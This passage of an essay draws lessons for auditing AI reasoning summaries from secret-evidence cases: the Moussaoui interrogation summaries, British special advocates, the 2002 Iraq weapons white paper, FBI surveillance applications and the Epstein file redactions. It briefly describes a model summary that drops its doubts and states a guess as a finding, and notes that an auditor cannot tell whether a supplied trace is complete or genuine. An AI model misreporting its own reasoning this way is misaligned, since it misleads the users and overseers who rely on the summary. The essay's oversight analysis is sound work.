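These instructions dealt well with the faults in the prosecutors' drafts, but they could not replace cross-examination. The defence could submit questions, but nobody had to put them to the witnesses. Gregory objected that the jury would never see the witnesses, and that Moussaoui could not ask them whether he had taken part in the attack or known about it. For that reason, Gregory would have ruled out the death penalty.

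Moussaoui pleaded guilty in April 2005, before the substitutions were finished, so the method was never tested in a contested trial. The jury that decided his sentence heard some of the substitutions. In one, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the attacks, said that Moussaoui was meant for a second wave, but Moussaoui testified that he was supposed to fly a fifth plane into the White House on 11 September. The jury declined to impose the death penalty, and Brinkema sentenced him to life in prison.

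### The recordings

A judge with recordings of the interrogations could have checked the reports against the witnesses' own words. Brinkema ordered the government to find out whether any existed. On 9 May 2003 it filed a CIA declaration that there were none, and in November 2005 it filed another covering more witnesses.

Both declarations were wrong. According to the ABA Journal's *Moussaoui Judge Not Told of Recorded Al-Qaida Interrogations*, the CIA told prosecutors about a recording on 13 September 2007, and they asked the agency to look for others. On 25 October the prosecutors Rosenberg, Novak and Raskin (2007) wrote to Brinkema and the appeals court to correct the record. Their letter repeated the court's question, whether the interrogations were being recorded in any format, and the original answer, "No." The CIA had two videotapes and a short audiotape of one of the witnesses.

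The letter described the CIA's search as apparently complete, in a passage quoted in emptywheel's *Did Mitchell and Jessen Have the Three OTHER Torture Tapes?* The government later found two more videotapes, of another prisoner whose testimony Moussaoui had sought. In December 2007 it also disclosed that hundreds of hours of tape of the prisoner Abu Zubaydah had been destroyed two years earlier. Brinkema had refused Moussaoui access to Zubaydah after privately reading summaries of his interrogations.

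The government argued that the errors had not harmed Moussaoui because he had pleaded guilty. The appeals judges read transcripts of the surviving recordings in private, found nothing in them about Moussaoui or the September plot, and let the conviction stand. They added that their 2004 ruling had not depended on whether recordings existed.

So the false answers may well have changed nothing for Moussaoui, but they are a serious warning about checks that rely on the word of whoever holds the secret. Brinkema had asked the right question. She learned that the answer was false more than four years later, and only because the CIA told the prosecutors and they told her. The government had made an earlier correction in May 2004, when it told the appeals court that the prosecution team had fed information into the interrogations. The court had already issued a ruling that assumed otherwise. At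 a hearing in another terrorism case in November 2007, Brinkema said she could no longer trust the CIA and other agencies to describe classified evidence, as the Associated Press reported in *Judge in 9/11 Conspirator Moussaoui's Case Questions Government Evidence in Terrorism Trials*.

An auditor of reasoning summaries could easily end up in Brinkema's position. If the AI company supplies both the summary and the trace, comparing them can show whether the summary is faithful to that trace, but not whether the trace is complete or is the one the model actually wrote.

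### The British rule: enough to answer the allegation

British courts have taken a different approach. Under a 2005 law, the Home Secretary could impose a control order, which restricted the liberty of someone reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. A judge reviewed each order, partly in closed hearings that excluded the suspect and their lawyers. A barrister with security clearance, called a special advocate, read the secret evidence and argued for the suspect. After reading it, the advocate needed the court's permission to communicate with the suspect.

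In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), three men under control orders challenged this system in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. The government had told one of them, known as AE, that he had a "considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training and activities before he came to Britain. It gave no place or date, so he could do little except deny the allegations.

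The nine judges ruled for the men, following a decision the European Court of Human Rights had issued that February. A suspect must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. This information, which lawyers call the gist, need not include the detailed evidence or its source. The European court gave the example of an allegation that someone attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. A suspect who was somewhere else can offer an alibi without learning who made the accusation.

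The hearing is unfair if the suspect gets only general assertions and the case depends decisively on secret evidence, however strong that evidence is. As under CIPA, the government can keep the evidence secret, but then it cannot rely on it and may lose the order. Baroness Hale had remarked in an earlier case that authorities in other countries, when pushed, found they could disclose more than they had first thought.

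One argument for the government was that secret evidence is sometimes so strong that nothing the suspect could say would make a difference. Lord Justice Sedley, who had dissented in the court below, answered that it is "seductively easy" to find a case unanswerable after hearing only one side. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, was not wholly convinced, because a control order needed only reasonable suspicion and he thought an experienced judge could sometimes be safely certain that no reply would dispel it. But he saw good reasons for a firm rule. In many other cases the suspect might have an innocent explanation that a judge would not think of, and the public should not have to take it on trust that justice had been done.

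### What special advocates cannot do

A special advocate is an improvement on a judge working alone to compare a summary with its source, because the advocate's task is to find fault. The main objection is that the advocate has to do this without the client's help. If a secret report places a suspect at a meeting, the advocate can point out contradictions in the report, but the suspect may be the only person who knows he was at a wedding that day. In AF's case, the trial judge found that the advocates had done everything reasonably possible, but that the arrangement had not worked without AF's instructions.

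Moussaoui's security-cleared lawyers could read classified evidence but could not discuss it with him. *United States v. Moussaoui* (2008), a brief from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), argued that this denied him effective counsel.

*Secret Evidence*, by the campaign group JUSTICE, lists further weaknesses, including limited access to evidence, a lack of accountability and too little judicial control over who is appointed as an advocate. Fifty of the advocates themselves opposed extending secret hearings to other civil cases and called the procedure inherently unfair, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government has still not made case for “inherently unfair” secret trials* (2012).

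Parliament extended the procedure anyway in 2013 and required a review after five years. The UK government did not announce one until 2021 and did not respond to its findings until 2024. By then, 25 special advocates had refused new appointments until the government fixed the system's defects, the Law Gazette reported. *The Government response to the independent report* maintained that the procedure properly balances open justice with national security.

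More staff and training would address some of these complaints, but the advocate would still lack the suspect's knowledge. The gist is therefore important because it lets the suspect work out what the advocate needs to know.

### Adequate for what?

Nobody can judge whether a summary is adequate without knowing what its reader will use it for. Moussaoui faced the death penalty, and his defense needed facts that the interrogators had no reason to write down. Accurate summaries of the interrogation reports could therefore be inadequate for him, even though the reports may have served intelligence officers well.

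The kettle summary gave the customer only the conclusion that the request came too late, which left little to reply to. Under the British rule, the shop would have to add that its records show delivery on 3 March. A customer with a photograph of the parcel arriving on 9 March could then reply. Under the American test, the summary would also have to include the 9 March date in the courier's log, because it supports the customer's side, even if the customer had no photograph.

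Neither version mentions the 45-day exception. Either would be enough for a customer who wants to dispute the delivery date, but not for an auditor checking whether the shop applies its refund rules consistently. If a company doesn't say what its reasoning summaries are for, an outside reviewer can't decide which omissions count as failures.

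## A public summary that lost its doubts: the 2002 paper on Iraqi weapons

In 2002 the US intelligence agencies wrote two papers on Iraq's weapons, a secret one for Congress and a public one that came to serve as a summary of the secret one. The public paper kept most of the secret paper's conclusions but dropped many of its doubts. For months its editors did not know whose name it would carry, and the official in charge later gave this as the reason for some of the changes.

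### Who wrote the two papers, and for whom

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most authoritative joint judgment US intelligence agencies make on a security question. Experts from each agency argue over a draft, and an agency that still disagrees can add a dissenting footnote. The process usually takes three to six months. In September 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on war with Iraq, four senators asked for an estimate, and the agencies produced one in about three weeks. They took much of the text from earlier papers, skipped the usual review by outside experts, and printed the estimate on 1 October.

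The public paper was started before the estimate. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) traces it to May 2002, when a committee of the White House's National Security Council asked for a paper on Iraq's weapons. The task went to Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia. A CIA analyst finished an early draft that month, but nobody had set a deadline, so Pillar's staff worked on it on and off all summer. By the time they decided it needed a stronger summary at the front, the estimate was under way. They declassified the estimate's key judgments, which were its opening summary, and edited them for the public.

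Senator Richard Durbin had meanwhile asked for an unclassified summary of the estimate so that "the American public can better understand this important issue". The agencies met his request with the same paper. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, released it on 4 October as the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), usually called the white paper.

### What the editors changed

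The White House later declassified the estimate's key judgments, and *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) reproduces them. Here is how five of them compare with the white paper.

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons programme | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Chemical weapons stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, "although we have little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
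| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies see a nuclear purpose; the Department of Energy thinks they "probably are not part of the program" | "Most intelligence specialists" see a nuclear purpose; "some" do not |
| Unmanned aircraft | "Probably intended" to deliver biological agents; Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts believe" this is probably the purpose |
| Ways to deliver biological agents | Bombs, missiles, aerial sprayers and covert operatives | The same list, "including potentially against the US Homeland" |

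The first two changes removed hedges. "We judge" marks a claim as an inference from incomplete evidence, and without it the sentence reads as a known fact. One edit went further and turned a remark about the limits of American knowledge into an accusation. Analysts had written in the estimate that they were probably "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's weapons efforts because Iraq was concealing them. In the white paper this became "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts".

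Pillar told the Senate committee's staff that the reason was style. In May he had advised the CIA analyst to avoid "we", because the government might publish the paper without a named author and readers would wonder who "we" were. He also thought the heading "Key Judgments" made it obvious that everything under it was an assessment.

The committee's staff checked this against a 1998 white paper on the same subject, which used "we" only once but still conveyed doubt, with phrases such as "Iraq probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests". In the 2002 paper, the editors changed the estimate's "we assess that Saddam does not yet have nuclear weapons" to say that he "probably" did not have them. They made the same substitution in a sentence about chemical fillings for missile warheads. So they knew how to remove the pronoun and keep the doubt, but did so only some of the time. This looks more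 like careless editing than a plan, since they left the alarming warhead claim hedged.

### The experts who disagreed

Iraq had been trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed they were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to enrich it for a bomb. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought they were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed and considered artillery rockets a much more likely use. It pointed to the very large number of tubes, the way Iraq had tested them, and how little Iraq had done to keep the purchases secret.

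A reader of the white paper could see that specialists disagreed about the tubes, but not that the nuclear experts were in the minority. The word "most" was also misleading, because two of the four agencies that favoured the centrifuge theory, the National Security Agency and the agency that handles satellite imagery, mainly collect intelligence rather than weigh all the evidence on a question. The four agencies that do weigh it were evenly split.

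Officials told the committee that they never mention disagreements between agencies in unclassified papers, because a hostile government could learn which cover story Americans would believe. If Iraq learned that an American agency thought the tubes were for rockets, it could claim they were. The concern is legitimate in general, but the white paper had already told Iraq that some American specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, so leaving out the Department of Energy's name protected very little. The editors could also have written that the agencies responsible for weighing the evidence were evenly divided, without naming them.

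The white paper also dropped a dissent from the Air Force, which had the main responsibility for technical analysis of unmanned aircraft. The head of Air Force intelligence had written in the estimate that the small size of Iraq's new drone "strongly suggests a primary role of reconnaissance", although the drone could in principle carry chemical or biological agents. The only sign of disagreement left in the white paper was the phrase "most analysts believe".

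In Frontline's *Paul Pillar*, an interview recorded after his retirement, Pillar pointed out that the Department of Energy and the Air Force had both nonetheless endorsed the estimate's main conclusions, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had a biological one. This is true, so the white paper did not hide disagreement with those conclusions by either of them. But the State Department's bureau did dissent on the nuclear programme as a whole. It found no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons, and it considered the tubes central to the argument that Iraq was. Someone who knew that the government's nuclear experts doubted the main physical evidence could reasonably have trusted the conclusion less.

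### The added threat to the United States

The estimate's judgment on biological weapons did not contain the words "including potentially against the US Homeland". The estimate discussed attacks on the United States separately. It said that Iraq was for now holding back from terrorist attacks there, and that it would probably attempt them if it feared an attack that threatened the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge. It expressed low confidence in any assessment of whether Saddam would attempt such attacks.

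The editors left that discussion out. Pillar said that the white paper was meant to cover only which weapons Iraq possessed. Another officer said that the agencies had little confidence in those judgments and that publishing them would be "basically telling Saddam what we think he is thinking". Either reason would justify leaving out the whole subject. But the added phrase brought the threat back in without its condition, and the committee's chapter on the white paper does not explain why. The condition mattered a great deal in October 2002, because Americans were debating whether to invade Iraq and, according to the estimate, an invasion was among the things most likely to provoke an Iraqi attack on American soil.

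### What the Senate committee concluded

In July 2004 the committee concluded that by removing the caveats the agencies had "misrepresented their judgments to the public", which could not read the classified version. It found that omitting the dissenting agencies' names had given readers an incomplete picture of the debate, and that the white paper's description of the threat to the United States was inconsistent with the estimate. It found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments about Iraq's weapons.

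Pillar thinks the committee looked for the wrong kind of pressure. In the Frontline interview, he said investigators had basically asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms. He said real pressure works through dozens of small wording choices made by people who know which answer is welcome. He also said he regretted his part in the white paper because its purpose was to strengthen the public case for war.

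The historian Prados (2008) takes a harsher view in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*. Prados compared the published paper with a draft from July 2002 and found that every change had strengthened the charges against Iraq, and that the changes closely matched comments from a Pentagon policy office. Prados inferred that the CIA had rewritten the paper to suit the administration.

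The July draft proves that the agencies were preparing a public case before any senator asked for an estimate. It is weaker evidence about why the text changed, because inserting the estimate's key judgments would have made the draft more alarming whatever the editors intended. The editors also left some frightening material out of the white paper's key judgments, including the estimate's judgment that the odds were even that Iraq had a smallpox weapon. According to Pillar, they doubted the report that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, so they left it out. The white paper was clearly meant as advocacy. Some of its sentences misled readers who took them as fact, but it is much less clear that anyone distorted those sentences deliberately.

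### Errors that were already in the estimate

The largest mistake was in the estimate itself, so a more faithful summary would have repeated it. The Senate committee's first conclusion was that most of the estimate's major judgments were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" appears in both texts without a hedge. By the summer of 2003, it was fairly clear to Pillar that the expected weapons were not there. The judgment about mobile biological laboratories rested mostly on one informant to whom American intelligence officers had never had direct access.

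Some doubts in the estimate's full text were already missing from the key judgments at the front. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's report, quotes a CIA biological weapons analyst who thought the sentence about Iraq's weapons should have begun with "we assess", because the full text contained such caveats. A State Department analyst said that with more time the key judgments could have better reflected "what was in the back of the book", and worried that many readers never get that far.

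The white paper's key judgments were therefore a summary of a summary. A reviewer who compared them only with the estimate's key judgments would have noticed that "we judge" was missing from the statement on the biological programme, but not that "we assess" had already been dropped from the sentence about Iraq's weapons. The committee thought more time might have corrected some minor inaccuracies, but it did not accept haste as an excuse for the deeper faults. Most of the analysts it interviewed said their basic conclusions would have been the same with more time.

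Few people could have made even the simpler comparison in time. Members of Congress could read the classified estimate before they voted, but Pillar said that very few did. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, the White House did not release a fuller version to the public until July 2003, four months after the invasion. An Australian parliamentary committee's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* then reprinted the released text and underlined everything missing from the 2002 version. Once both texts were available, finding the omissions took no expertise.

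### The British claim about 45 minutes

The British government published its own dossier on Iraq on 24 September 2002. It included a claim that Iraq could deploy some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Some newspapers took this to cover ballistic missiles. Intelligence staff had judged that the 45 minutes referred to the time needed to move battlefield munitions from forward stores to nearby military units, which was far less surprising.

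They had left that judgment out of the classified assessment as well as the dossier, so here too the fault in the public text came from its source. Lord Butler, who led an official review in 2004, concluded that neither document should have included the claim without explaining what it was believed to refer to. The review also found that the claim's validity had come into question after the war, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2004).

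Butler found no deliberate distortion, but did find a serious weakness in the dossier. The classified assessments had warned that intelligence on Iraq was limited, and the dossier did not make those warnings clear enough. The dossier said that some detail had to be withheld to protect sources, and Butler thought this might have led people to imagine fuller and firmer evidence behind it than existed. An AI company that tells users it has withheld reasoning for safety could give them the same false impression.

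### Confidence as part of the claim

Sherman Kent, often considered the founder of intelligence analysis as a profession, wrote in 1964 that analysts should show readers "what is certain knowledge and what is reasoned judgment". The Iraq papers are a good argument for holding summaries to the same rule. A summary should state each claim with the same confidence as the source. If people with relevant knowledge still dispute a material claim, the summary should report the dispute and as much about their expertise and reasons as secrecy allows.

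This makes support a stricter test than matching statements. The kettle summary passes the matching test but fails this one, because it said the model had "found" that the customer's request came too late, when the model could not determine which delivery date was right. Model-written reasoning summaries can lose doubts in this way, just as the white paper did. A version that kept the doubt would be only slightly longer: "The shop's records disagree about the delivery date. I relied on the order record, which puts the request outside the 30-day limit."

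## A source file behind every statement: FBI surveillance applications

When FBI agents ask a judge to let them wiretap or search someone they suspect of working for a foreign power, they must keep a document on file to support every factual statement in the request. A rule like this might have caught some of the places where the Iraq white paper dropped doubts. In three reports between 2019 and 2021, Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's inspector general, found that agents often broke the rule. Even if they had followed it, it would not have caught some of the most serious failures, in which agents left facts out of the request.

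### A judge who hears only one side

The request goes to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). The government must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Nobody represents the target before the court. Someone whose phone the police tap under an ordinary criminal warrant may be able to challenge the warrant later, but the target of a FISA order generally cannot challenge the order. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government can apply to renew it.

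The application is therefore a summary of an investigation, written for a reader who relies on it entirely. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes how the government prepares one. The case agent, who runs the investigation, sets out the facts on a form. A Justice Department lawyer drafts the application from the form and anything else the agent supplies, and senior officials approve it. Until July 2021, the official who swore to the facts worked at FBI headquarters, typically had no close knowledge of the case and relied on the field office.

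In November 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications from counterterrorism cases. The FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods procedures, named after the FBI lawyer who drafted them. They are meant to make every application "scrupulously accurate". The case agent compiles an accuracy file, or Woods File, with a supporting document for each factual statement. The agent also searches FBI databases to check whether the target has ever been under criminal investigation or worked as an FBI informant. The agent and a supervisor then sign a form confirming that they have checked every statement against the file. For a renewal, the agent must check the old statements again as well as the new ones.

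If a statement comes from an informant, the agent has to show only that the application reports it correctly, not that the statement is true. This is sensible, since a judge can weigh a claim when the application names or describes its source. But it makes the description very important, so the procedures require the agent who handles the informant to approve that description.

### What agents left out about Carter Page

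In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. It renewed the order three times, and the surveillance lasted about 11 months. DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019), based on more than a million documents and interviews with over 100 witnesses, found seven significant errors and omissions in the first application. Agents repeated all seven in the renewals and added ten more, for a total of 17.

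The Woods procedures should have caught some of these. The applications relied heavily on Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Trump's ties to Russia. Agents wrote that Steele's earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". They had not cleared this description with Steele's handling agent, who later said most of the reporting was uncorroborated and prosecutors had never used any of it in court. Agents also wrote that Steele was not the direct source of a news outlet's story, reasoning that he had shared his research only with the FBI and his client. A document in their Woods File showed he had also given the research to the State Department.

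But 12 of the 17 items on the inspector general's list begin with the word "Omitted". In a thirteenth, agents used the parts of a recorded conversation that fitted their theory and left out Page's denials.

In October 2016, the FBI cited Page's contacts with a Russian intelligence officer as evidence that he was a Russian agent, but did not tell the court that Page had reported those contacts to another US government agency. That agency had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, and an employee there thought he had described the contacts candidly. The FBI had received this information in August 2016.

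A supervisor checking that application would have gone through it sentence by sentence. The sentence about the Russian officer would have passed, because Page had been in contact with him. No sentence mentioned the other agency, so the supervisor would have had nothing to look up. The required database search would not have helped either, because it covered only past work for the FBI.

The Department's lawyer did ask about Page's relationship with the other agency. In September 2016 the case agent replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope", and said it fell between 2004 and 2007, when Page lived in Moscow. In June 2017 the FBI official who had to swear to the last renewal wanted a definite answer. An FBI lawyer forwarded an email from the other agency after inserting the words "not a source". As with the interrogation recordings in Moussaoui's case, asking the right question did not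 help, because the people who answered were on the side that held the secret.

An omission can also make a true statement misleading. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI an account that contradicted several of the claims in the application. In the second and third renewals, agents wrote that they had met this source and found the source "truthful and cooperative", but they did not mention the contradictions. In July 2018 the Justice Department, still unaware of the contradictions, cited the interview to the court as corroboration of Steele's reports.

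DOJ OIG found no evidence that the case agents had deliberately misled anyone, but it received no satisfactory explanation for the omissions. Agents mostly said that they had overlooked the information, had not thought it relevant, or could not remember why they had left it out. The Department later concluded that at least two of the four applications had not established probable cause.

### Twenty-nine more applications

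Horowitz ordered a wider audit because one politically charged case cannot show how common such errors are. The auditors visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 applications from more than 700 that those offices had submitted over five years. They compared each statement with the Woods File. They did not look for omitted facts or judge whether an error mattered.

*Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reported the first results that March. The FBI could not find the original Woods File for four of the applications, and for three of those it did not know whether one had ever existed. The other 25 all contained statements that the file contradicted or did not clearly support. They averaged about 20 problems each, and one had about 65.

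The FBI could have learned this from its own records. FBI and Department lawyers already checked some applications each year, and their reports on 42 applications from the same offices listed about 390 problems. Only three of the 42 had none, even though field offices knew in advance which application the lawyers would check and had time to find missing documents. Headquarters had never studied the reports together to see what was going wrong.

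By the time of the full audit in September 2021, the Department had told the court about 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. The auditors counted another 209 statements that lacked an adequate document in the Woods File, although the FBI later found support for them elsewhere. After the March memorandum, the FBI inventoried its files for more than 7,000 applications and found that at least 183 of the files were missing or incomplete.

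The auditors picked the 29 applications by hand to get a mixture of cases, so the sample can't be used to estimate an error rate for the rest. But they found problems in all eight offices and in every available file, which is strong evidence that agents were not following the procedures reliably.

### The Department's reply

The Department judged only four of the 209 errors to be material and said that none had undermined the case for surveillance. After the first 14 applications were reviewed, the FBI pointed out that they contained about 2,651 factual statements. Of the 64 statements flagged in that review, 29 had small discrepancies in spelling or dates and one had a material error.

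This is a reasonable defence of the surveillance orders. A misspelled name does not make a wiretap unjustified, and the court had asked whether any of the errors were material. Horowitz's office nevertheless objected that the public statements "appeared to display a tolerance for error". The FBI described 201 immaterial errors as including typing mistakes and slightly wrong dates, but did not mention that 124 of them were neither. In one of those 124, agents wrote that a target had returned from the country whose spies they were worried about, when the document in the file named a country on a different continent.

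The Department also decided which of its own errors were material. Under FBI policy, a fact is material if it is relevant to the outcome of the probable cause decision, and the office that files the applications makes this judgment. The FBI's field offices were even more lenient. In 30 instances, they told the auditors that something was not an error, but the Department's lawyers later reported it to the court as one. One field office dismissed an auditors' note as "subjective" and "not material to probable cause", but the lawyers found that it concerned a material omission.

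A more basic problem with the reply is that it mostly concerns statements agents had made. The worst damage in the Page case came from facts agents had left out, and the auditors did not look for omissions in the 29 applications. Even so, two of the four material errors were omissions. In one, agents reported a target's praise for an organisation but left out evidence that the target had only been trying to provoke the police.

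### Support and material coverage

The FBI's figures for the first 14 applications amount to a score for support. If 64 of 2,651 statements were faulty, the sources bore out about 98% of them. A score for completeness needs a separate fraction:

Support = statements in the summary that the source bears out ÷ all factual statements in the summary

Material coverage = material facts in the source that the summary reports ÷ all material facts in the source

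Engineers who test search engines use a similar pair of measures, which they call precision and recall. An invented example shows how the two can come apart. Suppose that agents suspect an aerospace engineer of spying and give a judge this summary:

> The engineer met a foreign consular officer three times in the spring. In April she copied 40 design files to a portable drive. An informant reports that the officer paid her. In June she flew to the officer's home country.

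The airline's record shows that in June she went on holiday to a different country, so the last sentence is false. The case file bears out the other three, and support is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. To work out coverage, someone has to read the whole case file and list the facts that could change a reasonable judge's mind:

| Material fact in the case file | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| She met the consular officer three times | Yes |
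| She reported each meeting to her employer's security office | No |
| She copied 40 design files to a portable drive | Yes |
| Her manager had asked her to copy them for a trade fair | No |
| An informant says the officer paid her | Yes |
| The informant has lied to the FBI before | No |

Material coverage is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. A careful supervisor following the Woods procedures would find and delete the false sentence about the flight. Support would rise to 100%, but coverage would stay at 50%, and the engineer would still look like a probable spy to the judge. All three missing facts favour the engineer. The fraction does not show this, so a reviewer should also list the omitted facts.

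A writer can easily get full support by keeping only the safest sentence, or full coverage by handing over the entire case file. Both scores also depend on how the reviewer divides the text, since a long sentence may contain several statements. The FBI has partly dealt with this problem for support. Since 2021, agents have had to mark the factual statements that need a document, for instance by numbering them, and a Department lawyer confirms that none was missed.

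Coverage takes much more work to measure, because somebody has to read the source to list the material facts. Many of the interviews and documents in the Page review served to build that list. A reviewer of a reasoning summary would likewise need the whole trace.

The statement to the court about the FBI's missing Woods Files had high support but poor coverage. In November 2020 the court learned that the FBI had accounted for all of its roughly 7,146 files, which was true in the sense that each application now had one. But the FBI did not say how many files its field offices had found missing or incomplete and then had to repair or rebuild. DOJ OIG concluded that the court could not have judged the extent of the problem from what it was told.

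### Making agents report contrary evidence

After the Page review, Horowitz (2019) recommended in *DOJ OIG FISA Report* that the form agents use to request surveillance be changed to identify any information that "tends to disprove" the allegation against the target or is inconsistent with it. The FBI's director ordered more than 40 corrective actions. In March 2020 the court found the proposed measures promising, according to a Justice Department filing, and required regular progress reports.

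Since July 2021 a supervisor has had to attest that the Department's lawyers have received all information that might reasonably cast doubt on the application. An agent from the field office now swears to the facts. The Department's lawyers also send the case agent a memorandum of common problems at the start of each application, including whether the target has ever reported to another government agency. These changes address what went wrong in the Page case, but they still rely on people close to the investigation to recognise contrary evidence. Several of the agents in that case said they had not seen why the missing facts mattered.

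A more promising reform began in May 2020, when Department lawyers started checking a sample of applications for material facts that agents had omitted. They carried out eight of these completeness reviews between August 2020 and February 2021, covering 42 applications. The reviews take a lot of time, but the lawyers told the auditors that they had already proved useful. Unlike the Woods procedures, they can reveal facts missing from the application.

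In September 2021 the inspector general's office considered only five of its ten new recommendations fulfilled. The recommendation on supervisors remained open because they still recorded their check of the Woods File with little more than a signature, as they had since at least 2011. The FBI was still considering whether someone independent of the investigation should verify the file.

All 29 applications in the audit predate these reforms, so its error counts cannot show whether the reforms worked. DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) is more recent, but it examines whether FBI staff follow the rules when they search communications that the government has collected under Section 702 of FISA, which permits surveillance of foreigners abroad. It does not examine whether agents now give judges the facts that count against an application.

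## Redactions that failed: the Epstein files and earlier releases

The lawyers who checked FBI surveillance applications looked for facts that agents had left out. A publisher can also make the opposite mistake and release something it meant to hide. The US Justice Department made both mistakes when it published its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. Its reviewers exposed the names of many of Epstein's victims and blacked out things they had no clear reason to hide.

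### Thirty days to publish everything

The Epstein Files Transparency Act, which President Trump signed on 19 November 2025, gave the Department of Justice 30 days to publish its unclassified records on Epstein and his accomplice, Ghislaine Maxwell. On the last day, the Department of Justice (2025) explained its method in a letter to Congress. Its lawyers could redact details that identified victims, images of child sexual abuse, anything that would jeopardise an active investigation, images of death or injury, and classified information. They also withheld some legally privileged material, such as internal deliberations, although the Act did not list privilege as a ground for redaction.

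The review began with 187 lawyers from the National Security Division, who read everything and marked what to hide. Another 25 lawyers, who specialised in privacy and disclosure, then checked the marks, and federal prosecutors in New York checked them again. Victims' lawyers had helped the Department compile more than 1,200 names of victims and their relatives for the reviewers to remove.

The Department did not finish in time. It published hundreds of thousands of pages on 19 December, more than 30,000 further files on 23 December, and over three million pages on 30 January 2026. It said the January release was the last, although Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, acknowledged that millions of pages remained unpublished. In mid-January, the Act's sponsors in Congress had asked a judge to appoint a neutral expert to oversee the release. Sisak and Neumeister (2026) reported that Jay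 Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, replied that the judge had no authority to appoint one.

### Readable text under old black boxes

Within days of the first release, social media users noticed they could read the text beneath some black boxes. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* attributed this to Justice Department officials drawing boxes over the words instead of removing them.

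Cohen, in *Botched Epstein redactions trace back to Virgin Islands’ 2020 civil racketeering case*, traced the faulty redactions to the office of the US Virgin Islands attorney general, who had sued Epstein's estate, rather than to the Justice Department. The attorney general's office put the file on a public court docket in 2021. A year later the file became an exhibit in a related case, and in December 2025 the Justice Department copied that case's whole docket onto its website. The hidden allegations had therefore been readable for more than four years before they caused a scandal.

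The Department's own redactions were technically sound, at least at first. In *A case study in PDF forensics*, written for a PDF industry association, Wyatt (2025) examined the 4,085 newly processed PDFs (9,659 pages) from 19 December. In the sample he opened, the Department had turned each page into a picture and blackened the picture itself, so no text remained underneath. He found black boxes with readable text underneath only in older court exhibits. He attributed those to the Department's past poor practice, but Cohen's account of the Virgin Islands file is more specific and probably right.

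The Department's letter to Congress distinguished the pages from the new review, which all carried a number beginning with "EFTA", from the previously public material, which had no such number. Few visitors to the website could have known this, and they could reasonably hold the Department responsible for whatever it posted. Software that finds text under black boxes had been available since 2011, so the Department could have checked the old filings before republishing them.

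### Names that nobody covered

The victims suffered much more from what reviewers failed to redact. After the January release, lawyers told a New York judge that sloppy redactions had turned the lives of nearly 100 victims "upside down". The Associated Press (2026) reported that the exposed material included names, email addresses and nude photographs with visible faces.

On 2 February the Department said it had withdrawn several thousand documents and media files and blamed "technical or human error". Clayton told the judges that the Department had taken down nearly everything victims or their lawyers had identified, along with a "substantial number" of documents it had found itself, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Justice Department says it's taken down Epstein-related files*.

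According to a second letter to the judges, on 5 February, victims and their lawyers were still supplying new names and identifiers, such as nicknames, email addresses and family names, and the Department was running extra searches for them. A search for a list of full names would have missed many of these. Michigan Public's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs* (2026) adds that a victim's first name sometimes appeared in one document and her surname in another, so readers could easily put the two together.

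The Department told NPR that 500 reviewers had worked on the files and that it had so far found victims' identifying details on 0.1% of the released pages. Fowler and Diaz (2026), in *Powerful people, random redactions*, calculated that this would mean more than 3,000 pages. A single page is enough to expose someone, so this error rate, though respectable for most clerical work, is a poor measure of how many people were harmed. It also included only the mistakes that somebody had already noticed.

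Fowler and Diaz also found errors in the other direction. Blanche had said reviewers hid every woman in the pictures except Maxwell, and hid men only when they could not otherwise hide a woman. But the files contained visible women's faces and hidden men's faces. In one text conversation, a black box covered Trump's face in a news article. A slide presentation about the investigation appears six times in the files, with different information blacked out in each copy.

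Annie Farmer, who had testified in court, described a list of about 50 names with only one redacted. She said there was no explanation for such poor work and suspected that it was intentional. Six conflicting copies of one presentation suggest haste and poor coordination more than intent, although they don't rule out her suspicion.

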